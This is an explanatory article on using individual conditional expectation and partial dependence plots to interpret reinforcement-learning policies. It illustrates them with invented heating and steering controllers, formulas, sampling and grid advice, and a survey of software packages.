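# Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots for explaining reinforcement-learning policies

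## What is there to explain in a reinforcement-learning policy, and what is an ICE plot?

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how a trained model's output changes with one of its inputs, using a separate curve for each of several real cases. To draw a curve, an analyst takes one case, changes a single input in small steps, keeps the other inputs fixed, and records the model's output at each step. Statisticians devised the plot for models that make predictions, such as a patient's risk of cancer or the number of bicycles a city will rent out on a given day. The same procedure works on models that make decisions, including the policies that reinforcement learning produces. For these models, the curves show how a decision would change if one part of the situation were different.

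### The vocabulary, through a heating system

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. For example, the agent could be a controller that heats a small office. This example is invented, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists a 2020 study by Kotevska and colleagues of an agent that controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning.

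Every fifteen minutes the controller receives four numbers: the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature, the hour, and the price of electricity. Together they make up the *state*, and each is a *feature*. The controller sets the heating power between 0 and 100 percent, which is its *action*. Fifteen minutes later it receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number whose formula the designer chose. Here the reward might be minus the cost of the electricity, minus a penalty for each degree the room is above or below 21 °C during working hours. The sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of this loop, say a week in January, is a *rollout*.

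Many agents receive only partial information about the true state, called an observation. The office controller, for instance, has no reading of how much heat the walls hold. This matters for ICE plots because an analyst can vary only the numbers that go into the model.

A *policy* is the function that turns a state into an action. A deterministic policy returns one action for each state, while a stochastic policy returns a probability for each possible action. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent this discounting with a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.99 per quarter-hour, a reward a day from now counts about 38 percent as much as an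 immediate one.

Actions therefore have delayed effects. Heating at six in the morning costs money immediately, but the benefit comes at eight, when people arrive. The *Q-value* of an action includes these later effects, because it is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Some agents choose actions directly from these estimates. In a Deep Q-Network, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, a neural network outputs a Q-value for every available action and the agent takes the action with the highest one. An office controller of this kind would need to choose from a few power levels instead of a continuous range. Other methods, such as the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization, train a network that outputs the policy itself. The "output" of a trained agent can therefore mean different things, and anyone who plots it has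 to choose which to show.

### Why nobody can read the policy from the weights

Some controllers need no plot. Suppose the heating followed the rule

power = 300 − 12 × indoor temperature − 2 × outdoor temperature

with the result cut off at 0 and 100. Anyone can see that, between those limits, a room one degree warmer gets 12 points less power, whatever the weather. Each coefficient is the effect of one feature.

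If we replace the rule with a neural network that has four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, the policy contains 4,545 adjustable numbers, which is very small for a network. We can inspect all of them, so the term "black box" is a little misleading, but none of them is the effect of outdoor temperature on heating power. Outdoor temperature enters through 64 different weights, mixes with the other three features in every unit of the first layer, passes through a nonlinear function and then mixes again. How much any one weight matters depends on how the units around it respond, which changes from state to state. Different sets of weights can also produce the same policy. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the policy.

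Cheng and colleagues treat this opacity as a barrier to using such agents in healthcare, autonomous driving and finance, where people need to check how an agent makes decisions before they rely on it. One response is to train a policy in a form people can read, such as a set of rules, a small decision tree or an equation, which Saulières classes as *intrinsic* explanation. The alternative is *post-hoc* explanation, which leaves the network unchanged and explains it after training.

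ICE plots are post-hoc and model-agnostic, meaning that an analyst needs only to feed states to a trained policy and read its outputs. The analyst could draw ICE plots for a heating policy that a vendor supplies as sealed software, without seeing the weights, reward formula or training data.

However, an ICE plot explains a policy only in a narrow sense. It shows how the output depends on the inputs, but not why training produced this policy rather than another. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defends roughly this conception of explanation, arguing that because a policy determines behaviour, a sound way to explain behaviour is to analyse how the policy uses the features of a state to arrive at the probability of each action. The paper's example is how an agent's horizontal position influences the probability that it moves in a certain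 direction. An ICE curve comes close to plotting this influence directly, for one state at a time.

### One decision or the whole policy

The office manager might ask why the heating ran at 80 percent at seven on Tuesday morning, or how the controller generally treats cold mornings. An explanation of a single action is *local*, and an explanation of the whole policy is *global*. A correct local explanation can still mislead anyone who generalises from it. For example, the outdoor temperature may have had a large effect on the heating at seven on Tuesday but have none on a mild afternoon.

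A single ICE curve is local because it is drawn for one state. Averaging the curves gives a global view, according to *Feature Effects*, a chapter of SLDS LMU's university course on interpretable machine learning. The full plot falls between the two because it shows local explanations together on shared axes. Any conclusion about the whole policy is an inference from the states plotted.

ICE plots belong to what Cheng and colleagues call feature-level explanation, which concerns the parts of the agent's input that influence its decision. Their survey has three other categories. State-level methods look for the moments in a rollout that mattered most to the agent's performance, such as, perhaps, the hour before the office opened. Dataset-level methods trace the policy back to influential training experiences, and model-level methods build policies that are interpretable from the start.

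Much of the feature-level work explains agents that play video games from images, typically with saliency maps, which highlight the influential pixels. In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 54 works on feature importance. Of these, 32 use saliency maps and 15 use SHAP or LIME, two general-purpose techniques that score each feature's influence on a particular output. The review's taxonomy has no heading for ICE plots or partial dependence.

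An ICE curve also shows something those scores can't. For the decision at seven on Tuesday, an importance method assigns one number to the indoor temperature, whereas an ICE curve shows the power the controller would have chosen at 17 °C, at 18 °C and so on, so that a threshold or a reversal becomes visible. Cheng and colleagues complain that feature-level methods tend to explain low-level inputs and leave the higher-level decision process unexplained, and this probably applies to ICE curves too. A curve may show that the controller heats hard at six in the morning, but it is the analyst's interpretation that the controller does so to prepare for eight o'clock.

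### The two formulas

Suppose an analyst has collected *n* states from rollouts of the agent. Each of them is an *instance*. Let *f* stand for the policy's output, a single number such as the heating power, and pick one feature to vary, number *j* in the list; here it is the indoor temperature. The ICE curve of instance *i* is

f_i(x) = f(x, the other features of state i)

In words: take state *i*, overwrite feature *j* with the value *x*, keep everything else, and read off the policy's output. Letting *x* run through a range of values traces the curve. The partial dependence curve is the mean of all the ICE curves:

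PD(x) = (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_n(x)) / n

That is, we set feature *j* to *x* in all *n* states, average the outputs, and repeat for the next value of *x*. The manual for scikit-learn, a Python library that draws both kinds of plot, gives the same two definitions on its page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*.

The table below works this through for three invented states of the office controller. The entries are heating power in percent.

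| Instance | 17 °C indoors | 19 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 07:00, −5 °C outside, truly 19 °C indoors | 95 | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| 2: 14:00, 4 °C outside, truly 21 °C indoors | 70 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 3: 23:00, 10 °C outside, truly 23 °C indoors | 30 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean (partial dependence) | 65 | 48 | 28 | 10 |

Each of the first three rows is an ICE curve, and the bottom row is the partial dependence curve. In the first row, the room was actually at 19 °C, so 80 percent is the power the agent chose. The other entries, 95, 55 and 25, are the powers the policy would choose if only the indoor temperature were different. If the policy is deterministic, every ICE curve passes through one real decision, and the rest of the curve is hypothetical.

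The horizontal axis is temperature, though it is easy to misread as time. The first row varies the office temperature from 17 to 23 degrees while holding the hour at seven o'clock and the price fixed, so it doesn't describe an office warming up over a morning. In a rollout, the hour would advance, the price might change, and the agent would act again every fifteen minutes.

The mean in the bottom row is a fair summary of the curves' direction because all three fall, but it would be a poor summary if some rose while others fell.

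### Where the plots and the name come from

Partial dependence plots, which show averages, preceded ICE plots. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced them in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), a paper mainly about gradient boosting, which builds a predictor out of many small decision trees. Such a predictor may have a dozen inputs, but a plot can show its output as a function of only one or two. Friedman therefore averaged the predictions over the remaining inputs, using their values in the training data. He noted that this works for any black-box predictor, including neural networks, and that the average is a useful summary as long as the shape of the curve does not depend too strongly on the other inputs.

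He also proposed checking that condition by computing the curve separately for a few randomly chosen training cases and comparing these curves with the mean. These are ICE curves, though he described them in only one passage and did not use that name. Alex Goldstein, Adam Kapelner, Justin Bleich and Emil Pitkin named them and made them the main display in a 2013 preprint, later published as the journal article *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2015). The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* explains that an ICE plot has one line per instance, whereas a partial dependence plot has one line overall.

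The name fits policies badly. It comes from regression, where a model estimates the expected value of an outcome given the inputs: the average number of bicycles rented on days with this temperature and this humidity, for example. Each curve then traces such a conditional expectation for one individual case. The office controller's 80 percent is not an estimate of anything. It is the network's output, and the heating runs at that power. (A curve of Q-values would come closer to the original meaning, because a Q-value estimates an expected total of future rewards.)

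An ICE curve of a deterministic policy's action shows exactly what the policy would do in each plotted state, although the agent may never receive some of those states. The action isn't an estimate of anything outside the policy, so the curve can't be wrong in the way a regression curve can when its model has learned the wrong relationship between temperature and bicycle rentals.

The word "conditional" can also mislead. In the textbook sense, a conditional expectation would be the average heating power over every moment in the controller's logs when the room was at 17 °C. This differs from partial dependence. Most of those moments would fall in cold weather, so the average would mix the policy's response to a cold room with its response to a cold day. Friedman set this alternative aside because it picks up apparent effects that come only from the association between inputs. ICE and partial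 dependence curves avoid the mixture by overwriting the indoor temperature and leaving the weather unchanged. However, some of the resulting states may never have occurred in any office, such as 17 °C indoors during a heatwave with the windows open. scikit-learn's manual calls such combinations "absurd data points" and warns that correlated features will produce them.

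## How is an ICE plot of a policy made, step by step?

To draw an ICE plot, an analyst needs a sample of states, a list of values for one feature, and a way to run the policy on edited states. The steps below adapt the procedure in *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* to the office heating controller.

1. Collect *n* states, say 200 from the controller's winter rollouts.
2. Choose the feature to vary, such as the indoor temperature.
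3. Choose a *grid*, the list of *d* values the feature will take. Here it could be 50 temperatures from 16 to 24 °C.
4. Copy each state once per grid value, which gives 10,000 copies.
5. In each copy, overwrite the indoor temperature with the grid value and leave the other features alone.
6. Run the policy on every copy and record the output, here the heating power.
7. Draw one line per original state, with the grid on the horizontal axis and the output on the vertical axis.

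In pseudocode, with *j* as the position of the varied feature:

```
for each state s in the sample:
    for each value x in the grid:
        c = a copy of s
        c[j] = x
        curve[s][x] = policy(c)
    draw curve[s] against the grid
    put a dot at (s[j], policy(s))
```

If the policy is stochastic, the analyst should record the probability of an action or the average action, because randomly drawn actions would make the lines jagged by chance.

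Plotting one feature takes *n* × *d* policy evaluations, which is 10,000 here, or 40,000 for all four features. The dots add one evaluation per state. A network the size of the office controller's performs about 4,400 multiplications per evaluation, so a laptop can finish 10,000 evaluations in well under a second. Once the analyst has the 200 states, the plot needs no further steps in the environment. The controller acts every fifteen minutes, so running 10,000 steps in a real office instead would take 104 days.

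The original algorithm in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* evaluates every curve at each value of the feature that occurs in the data, instead of using a separate grid. The number of evaluations can therefore grow with the square of the sample size, up to 40,000 for 200 states and 25 million for 5,000 states.

Before plotting, the analyst should check that the policy performs reasonably well. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) shows why, using an agent that controls industrial air compressors. After only five training iterations, SHAP scores ranked the level of one compressor as the most influential input, while in well-trained agents the pressure and the first demand forecast mattered most. According to the paper, such early rankings may reflect noise or the network's random starting weights. The comparison covers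 a single configuration and uses SHAP, but the same problem probably affects ICE plots. A half-trained policy's curves would accurately show what it does, which could help with debugging, but they would be poor evidence of a control strategy.

### Which states to start from

In supervised learning, the obvious instances to plot are the rows of the training table. A policy has no exact equivalent, because the agent generates its own data, which change as the policy improves. The advice that follows is based on the definition of an ICE curve, not on experiments with policies.

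Rollouts of the trained policy are the default source of states, because they contain states in roughly the proportions the agent encounters them, as long as the analyst turns off any random exploration left over from training.

Some agents, including Deep Q-Networks, also have a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they learn from. The buffer may contain states that only earlier, worse versions of the policy reached, such as an office at 12 °C at noon. These states can show how the current policy would respond to a bad situation, but their average curve doesn't describe how the policy normally operates.

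Logged human data can help before anyone installs the controller. If a caretaker used to set the heating by hand, their records show which situations arose, and ICE curves drawn from those records show what the policy would have done in each. Once the policy takes over, though, it may keep the building in quite different states from those in the records.

Using only starting states, the first state of each rollout, gives the narrowest view. If every rollout of the office controller begins at midnight on a Monday, the plot covers only Monday midnights. Starting states would make more sense for a policy whose first decision matters most, such as one that recommends initial treatment for newly admitted patients.

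Successive states of one rollout are nearly alike. Two hundred consecutive states of the office controller cover 50 hours, perhaps within a single cold spell. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, 200 states cover only four seconds. Curves drawn from such states would almost coincide, so the policy would appear to respond the same way everywhere. It's better to pool the states from many rollouts, spread over the winter, and sample at random from the pool. Taking one state from each rollout also avoids near-duplicates, but it gives short rollouts too much weight if their lengths differ.

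Random sampling can miss rare conditions. If severe frost accounts for 1 percent of the states, a sample of 200 will contain two frosty states on average, and about one sample in eight will contain none. The analyst can add frosty states deliberately, but frost will then have more weight in the partial dependence curve than it has in operation. scikit-learn's documentation for *partial_dependence* describes sample weights that can correct this average but don't affect the individual curves.

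ICEbox, an R package by three of the four statisticians who named ICE plots, can also choose a subset whose values of the varied feature are evenly spread across the data (Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich, 2026, *Package {ICEbox}*). This is of limited help because step 5 overwrites that feature, so its original value doesn't affect the curve. The curves differ because of the other features, so an analyst who wants variety should spread the sample over those.

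### Choosing the grid

By default, scikit-learn uses 100 equally spaced values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. This keeps outliers from stretching the axis, but it can cut off the conditions of most interest. Suppose electricity costs between 20 and 30 cents 97 percent of the time and up to 90 cents during shortages. The default grid would end below 30 cents, so the plot would not show how the controller handles a price spike. In version 1.7 and later, the analyst can supply the grid values directly.

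The grid can also use quantiles instead of equal steps, with roughly equal numbers of states between neighbouring values. This gives the most detail where the agent spends most of its time. For the electricity price, a quantile grid of 50 values would have only one or two above 30 cents, and the curve there would be little more than a straight line between distant points. The R function *ice*, which is separate from ICEbox, offers both kinds of spacing. By default, it uses 49 grid points and trims the outer 1 percent at each end.

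For a controller, it is probably better to start with equal steps over the whole operating range, because analysts often draw the plot to examine rare conditions. The analyst can then show where the data lie with a *rug*, a row of small ticks along the axis at the feature's real values. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* recommends a rug when the values are unevenly distributed.

The step size matters too, because policies can switch abruptly. If the controller turns the heating off at 20.3 °C, a plot with a grid of whole degrees will show a slope between 20 and 21 °C, as if the controller reduced the power gradually. Adding grid values in that range will reveal the jump.

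For a categorical feature, such as the day of the week, the grid is the list of categories. Some quantities occupy several entries of the state. For example, designers often encode the hour as a sine and a cosine so that 23:45 and midnight get similar numbers. Changing only the sine would usually give a pair that matches no time of day, so the analyst should vary the hour itself and recompute both entries. The original ICE algorithm can change several entries together, but scikit-learn's ICE plots vary only one, so this case needs a custom loop.

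Many training programs also rescale each feature before it reaches the network, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the indoor temperature has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the network receives 17 °C as −1.5. The analyst should choose the grid in degrees, convert each value exactly as the training program did, and label the axis in degrees. Without the conversion, a raw input of 17 would correspond to 54 °C. If the program continually updates its means and standard deviations, the analyst must freeze them first, or the 10,000 artificial copies will shift them. The output may also need converting, such as from a scale of −1 to 1 back to heating power in percent.

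### Drawing the lines

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* marks each curve with a dot at the instance's actual value. For the 07:00 state in the earlier table, the dot would be at 19 °C and 80 percent. It is the only point on the curve that shows a real decision. Because the real value often falls between two grid values, the pseudocode runs the policy once more on the unedited state.

The analyst can also use the dots to check the code. If the policy is deterministic, each dot from one of its own rollouts should match the logged action. A mismatch points to an error, such as a missing conversion, that the analyst should find before interpreting the curves.

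Two hundred lines on the same axes tend to merge into a solid band, so it's usually clearer to draw a few dozen at random. The analyst can still compute all 200 and average them. When scikit-learn draws both kinds of curve, for example, it samples the ICE lines but calculates the partial dependence curve from the full dataset. A sample can easily miss a small group of unusual curves. If five of the 200 curves behave differently, a random 40 will miss all five about a third of the time. Drawing several different samples takes little effort and makes this less likely.

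### Policies with memory

Some policies receive several past readings as well as the current one. Suppose a version of the office controller receives the last four indoor temperatures, and in one state they are 18.4, 18.6, 18.8 and 19.0 °C, oldest first. An analyst who wants to know what the controller would do at 21 °C could edit these readings in at least three ways.

| Edit | Readings the policy receives (°C) | Situation they describe |
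|---|---|---|
| Change the latest reading only | 18.4, 18.6, 18.8, 21.0 | The room warmed by 2.2 degrees in fifteen minutes |
| Shift every reading equally | 20.4, 20.6, 20.8, 21.0 | A warmer room, warming at the original rate |
| Set every reading to 21 | 21.0, 21.0, 21.0, 21.0 | A room that has held steady for 45 minutes |

The first edit follows the definition of an ICE curve literally, because each reading is a separate entry of the state. But it creates a sudden jump in temperature, so a policy that responds to the rate of warming might cut the power sharply, and the curve would mix that response with the response to a warm room. Shifting the whole history avoids this problem and is usually closer to what people mean when they ask about a warmer office. A plot should be labeled with the edit it uses, since the three can give different curves for the same policy and state.

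A *recurrent* policy instead stores its history in a hidden state, a list of numbers that its network carries from each time step to the next. Its output depends on both the hidden state and the current reading. The analyst should save the hidden state with each sampled state and use it for every copy of that state. The resulting curve shows the effect of changing one reading while the hidden state stays fixed. Starting from a blank hidden state would treat each sampled state as the beginning of a rollout, and the dots would probably no longer match the log.

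To change the history of a recurrent policy, the analyst has to replay the earlier readings with altered temperatures so that the network recomputes its memory. With a day of readings (96 steps) per state, the plot needs 960,000 evaluations instead of 10,000. The analyst still doesn't have to run the environment, but the replayed history is somewhat artificial because it leaves out the effect of the controller's response. In a warmer office, the controller would have chosen less heating, which would have changed the later temperatures.

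### Which policies suit the method

ICE plots work best when the state consists of a modest number of named quantities on meaningful scales, such as temperatures, prices, speeds, or the compressor agent's pressure readings and demand forecasts. Each feature needs its own plot, so four features are manageable but forty would be too many to examine carefully. According to scikit-learn's user guide, analysts usually choose which features to plot from among the most important ones.

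Raw pixels don't fit this description. An agent that plays Atari games typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Brightening one pixel has no meaning in the game and will rarely change the action, while something that does matter, such as the position of a ball, is spread over many pixels. An analyst who controls the game's software can instead move the ball, redraw the frames and give them to the policy. The plot then has a meaningful axis, although the ball's position is not itself an input to the policy.

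Text is even harder to plot because language models receive it as a sequence of numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words. The words have no natural order along an axis, so the shape of a line drawn through them would be meaningless.

### Available software

For many policies, the simplest option is to implement the pseudocode above, which takes about a dozen lines of Python. The established ICE packages save work on the plotting, but they are designed for predictive models.

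ICEbox is the most flexible of them. It accepts any function that takes a model and a table of inputs and returns one number per row, so an analyst can wrap a policy in such a function. Goldstein and colleagues make the model's training outcomes an optional input, so the analyst can leave them out for a policy, which has none. ICEbox adds the dots by default and can colour the lines by a second feature, group similar curves, and draw centred and derivative versions. By default, the horizontal axis shows quantiles instead of the feature's own units, so a steep line doesn't necessarily mean a large change per degree, but an option restores the original scale. Since many policies are Python networks, the analyst may need a way to call Python from R.

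scikit-learn works in Python but accepts only a fitted estimator, its term for a trained model with standard prediction methods. The analyst therefore has to write a small wrapper class around the policy. For an agent with a few discrete actions, the wrapper can return their probabilities, and a setting selects which action to plot. The page for scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* describes a plot with up to 1,000 ICE lines by default and ticks at the deciles of the feature. It lists no option for dots at the actual values. The separate *partial_dependence* function returns the raw numbers, which the analyst can plot in any other way.

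PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable machine learning, builds its ICE plots on scikit-learn and samples 2,000 instances by default. Its page *ICE (Individual Conditional Expectation)* demonstrates the plots only on a model that predicts bicycle rentals, and it calls the setting that requests the plot "global_ice" in the text but "ice" in the code. Another Python library, alibi, can compute ICE curves at grid points the user supplies (Seldon, *Source code for alibi.explainers.partial_dependence*).

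The Python package explainable_rl is designed for reinforcement learning but doesn't offer ICE plots. Explainable-RL's *explainable_rl.explainability package* lists only partial dependence and SHAP tools. The package is for tabular agents that make pricing and business decisions, according to the project's page, Explainable-RL's *explainable rl*. A tabular agent divides each feature into bins and stores a Q-value for every combination of bins and action, so the package would not suit a neural-network policy.

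Explainable-RL's partial dependence curve also differs from the average of ICE curves. *Source code for explainable_rl.explainability.pdp* averages the Q-values over all the other features, then plots the action with the highest average. Suppose three combinations of weather and hour share the same indoor temperature. Low power has the higher Q-value by 1 point in two of them, and high power has the higher Q-value by 10 points in the third. The package would plot high power, although the agent chooses low power in two of the three cases. The average also gives every combination equal weight, even those the agent rarely met, though bars behind the curve show how many samples are in each bin of the plotted feature. An analyst could get ICE curves from the same table of Q-values by fixing the other features at the bins of a real state and looking up the best action at each indoor temperature.

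## What does a partial dependence curve hide that ICE curves show?

When some ICE curves rise and others fall, the partial dependence curve can be flat.

Consider an invented policy that keeps a car pointing in a chosen direction. Its state has two features: the gear and the heading error, which is the number of degrees by which the car points too far to the left. The action is the steering angle in degrees, with positive angles to the left. The policy is

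forward: steering angle = −0.5 × heading error

reverse: steering angle = +0.5 × heading error

The sign has to change because a car with its wheels turned left swings its nose left when it drives forward and right when it backs up. If the car points 10 degrees too far left, it should steer 5 degrees right in forward gear and 5 degrees left in reverse.

An analyst collects 100 states in each gear and varies the heading error from −20 to 20 degrees. The ICE curves form two bundles of straight lines with opposite slopes that cross at zero. At an error of 10 degrees, the partial dependence curve is the average of 100 values of −5 and 100 values of +5, which is 0. The values cancel in the same way at every other error, so the partial dependence curve is a flat line at zero. Anyone who saw only that line would conclude that the policy ignores the heading error, even though the policy responds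 to it in every state.

### The average depends on the mix of states

The two slopes cancel only because the sample has equal numbers of forward and reverse states. If a share *p* of the states is in forward gear, the slope of the partial dependence curve is

−0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 − p

With 75 percent of the states in forward gear, the partial dependence curve has a slope of −0.25. For a car that points 10 degrees too far left, the average steering angle is 2.5 degrees to the right. The policy never steers at that angle for such a car, because it steers 5 degrees to the right in forward gear and to the left in reverse.

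Samples from a car park and a motorway would therefore give different partial dependence curves for the same policy. The ICE curves would have the same slopes in both samples, and only the number of curves in each bundle would differ.

The flat line looks suspicious, since a steering policy ought to use the heading error. The problem is harder to notice when the sample is more lopsided. With 98 percent of the states in forward gear, the average slope is −0.48, which looks like a sensible policy with a slope of about −0.5. An ICE plot of 200 states from this sample would still contain four lines, for the reverse states, that slope the opposite way. However, if the sample had no reverse states, the ICE plot would show a single bundle of lines and nothing about how the policy steers in reverse.

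Curved effects can cancel too. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, simulated data from the formula

Y = X1² × X2 × (1 + X3) + noise

in which the three features are independent and X3 has a mean of −1. The factor 1 + X3 is therefore zero on average, and so is the partial dependence on X1, even though X1 has a strong effect in most individual cases. Liu and Hiabu trained several kinds of model on 100,000 samples each, and every model's partial dependence curve for X1 was close to zero. Collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped, because the cancellation comes from the distribution of X3. If X3 had a mean of 0 instead, with X2 still averaging −1 as in their simulation, the same formula would give a partial dependence curve of −X1².

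### Sharp switches can average to a gentle slope

An average can also misrepresent the shape of the individual curves even when they all go in the same direction. Another invented policy turns a heater on (1) or off (0). The heater is on below 19 °C if the room is occupied and below 15 °C if it is empty. The room is occupied in 60 percent of the sampled states.

| Indoor temperature | ICE curve, occupied room | ICE curve, empty room | Partial dependence |
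|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 15 °C to just under 19 °C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 19 °C and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every ICE curve is a single sharp step from 1 to 0, so in any given state the policy has the heater either on or off, with no randomness. Between 15 and 19 °C the partial dependence curve is at 0.6, which means that the heater would be on in 60 percent of the sampled states if each room were at that temperature. This value is easy to misread as 60 percent power, or as a policy that turns the heater on at random six times in ten.

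With two thresholds, the average still has two visible steps, and a careful reader might guess the cause. The steps disappear when there are many thresholds. Suppose the threshold also depends on the hour and the weather, and is spread evenly between 15 and 21 °C across the sampled states. The partial dependence curve at any temperature then equals the share of states with a higher threshold, so it falls in a straight line from 1 at 15 °C to 0 at 21 °C.

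That line makes the controller appear to reduce its power gradually as the room approaches a comfortable temperature. A controller that really did this from 15 to 21 °C would have exactly the same partial dependence curve, but its ICE plot would contain sloping lines instead of steps at many different temperatures.

Near its threshold, the on/off controller may switch the heater repeatedly, which the gradual controller would not do. A thermometer error of 0.1 °C can also turn the heater fully on or off, while the slope of the average curve suggests a change of less than 2 percent.

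Psychologists have had the same problem with learning curves. If each person discovers a rule suddenly, but at a different time, the group's average performance rises gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by William Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. According to *Slow or sudden*, researchers noted this problem in the 1930s, but group averages still contributed to the view that such learning is slow and gradual.

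### When the average is faithful

The partial dependence curve has the right shape for every state if the policy's output is *additive* in the varied feature and the rest. This means that the output is a sum of two parts, where *g* depends only on the varied feature and *h* depends only on the other features:

f(x, other features) = g(x) + h(other features)

Two lines of algebra show why this is enough. For any two instances *i* and *k*, and with PD for partial dependence,

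f_i(x) − f_k(x) = h(others in i) − h(others in k)

PD(x) = g(x) + average of h

The right-hand side of the first line doesn't contain *x*, so the vertical gap between the two curves is constant and they are parallel. The second line has the same *g*(x) as every ICE curve, so the partial dependence curve is parallel to all of them.

Two features interact when the policy's output cannot be written in this additive form. The steering policy multiplies the heading error by a number that depends on the gear, and no sum of a heading part and a gear part can reproduce that. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) connects the additive definition to an older one based on derivatives, in which two features interact if the slope for one changes as the other changes. The additive definition is safer for policies. For example, the heater's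 output has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so a check of slopes away from the jump would miss the interaction with occupancy.

Parallel curves are probably uncommon for policies with a limited range of actions, because the limits themselves create interactions. For example, the heating rule from the beginning (300 − 12 × indoor temperature − 2 × outdoor temperature, cut off at 0 and 100) is additive without the cut-off, and every ICE curve for indoor temperature falls by 12 points per degree. With the cut-off, the curves bend at different places. When it is −5 °C outside, the controller stays at full power until the room reaches 17.5 °C, but when it is 10 °C outside, it starts reducing the power at 15 °C. If half the states come from each kind of weather, the average curve falls by 6 points per degree between 15 and 17.5 °C, even though half the individual curves are flat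 in that range and the other half fall by 12 points per degree.

When ICE curves are not parallel, an analyst should check whether the curves have reached a limit before looking for a more complicated explanation.

### Centred and derivative ICE plots

It's hard to judge by eye whether dozens of lines are parallel when they start at very different heights. *Centred ICE* removes the differences in height by subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point x*:

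centred f_i(x) = f_i(x) − f_i(x*)

All the curves then pass through zero at the reference point. If the output is additive, they coincide everywhere, so the analyst only has to check whether there is one line or many. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* recommends the lowest or highest observed value as the reference, and *midr* (2025), which describes an R package for interpreting black-box models, gives the lowest as the typical choice. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) calls the operation anchoring. For a policy, a value with a practical meaning, such as a target temperature, may be better because edited states are least likely to resemble real ones at the extremes.

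Here are the three invented heating curves from the earlier table, centred at 17 °C. The entries are changes in heating power, in percentage points.

| Instance | 17 °C indoors | 19 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 07:00, −5 °C outside | 0 | −15 | −40 | −70 |
| 2: 14:00, 4 °C outside | 0 | −20 | −45 | −65 |
| 3: 23:00, 10 °C outside | 0 | −16 | −26 | −30 |
| Mean | 0 | −17 | −37 | −55 |

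In the original table, the morning and afternoon curves looked quite different because they started at 95 and 70 percent. After centring, they are never more than 5 points apart, so the controller responds to indoor temperature in much the same way in both states. The late-evening curve falls less than half as far, and the mean of −55 at 23 °C describes none of the three well.

Centring also removes information. The late-evening curve started at 30 percent, so it could not have fallen by more than 30 points. It looks less responsive at least partly because it reached the lower limit. The centred table does not show this, so it's best to keep the ordinary ICE plot beside the centred one.

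*Derivative ICE* plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. If the output is additive, all the curves have the same slope at any given value of the feature, and the plot again shows a single line. For the steering policy, it would show two horizontal lines, one at −0.5 and one at +0.5. The original version also plots the standard deviation of the slopes along the bottom, which peaks where the slopes differ most.

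This locates an interaction along the axis. For the heating curves, we can estimate the slopes by dividing each change in power by the two degrees between columns:

| Instance | 17 to 19 °C | 19 to 21 °C | 21 to 23 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 07:00 | −7.5 | −12.5 | −15 |
| 2: 14:00 | −10 | −12.5 | −10 |
| 3: 23:00 | −8 | −5 | −2 |

The slopes differ by at most 2.5 points per degree in a cold room, but by up to 13 in a warm room. The other features therefore affect the temperature response mainly when the room is warm.

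Derivative plots work badly for policies that switch abruptly between actions. The on/off heater's slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, and its estimated slope at the threshold depends on the grid. It is −10 per degree with steps of 0.1 °C and −100 with steps of 0.01 °C. The algorithm in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* smooths each curve before computing the slope, which would spread the switch over a range of temperatures. An ordinary ICE plot shows the thresholds of these policies more clearly.

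### Evidence from fitted models

The steering and heating policies are invented, with interactions built in by hand. Alex Goldstein and his co-authors tested whether the plots can also recover an interaction that a model has learned from noisy data. Their simulation used the formula

Y = 0.2 × X1 − 5 × X2 + 10 × X2 × [1 if X3 ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

The three features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise was normal with a standard deviation of 1. The slope for X2 is −5 when X3 is negative and +5 otherwise, so X3 has the same role as the gear in the steering policy.

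One simulation fitted a gradient boosting model to 1,000 generated observations. The partial dependence curve for X2 was nearly flat, which suggested that X2 had no meaningful relationship with the prediction. But the ICE curves split into one group that rose roughly in a straight line and another that fell.

They then varied X3 in the same model. The partial dependence curve was again flat, because crossing zero raises the prediction for some values of X2 and lowers it for others. In the derivative ICE plot, almost all of the disagreement between curves lay between −0.025 and 0.025, close to the true switching point of 0. This suggests that derivative plots can help find where a feature starts to matter, even though smoothing blurs the exact location.

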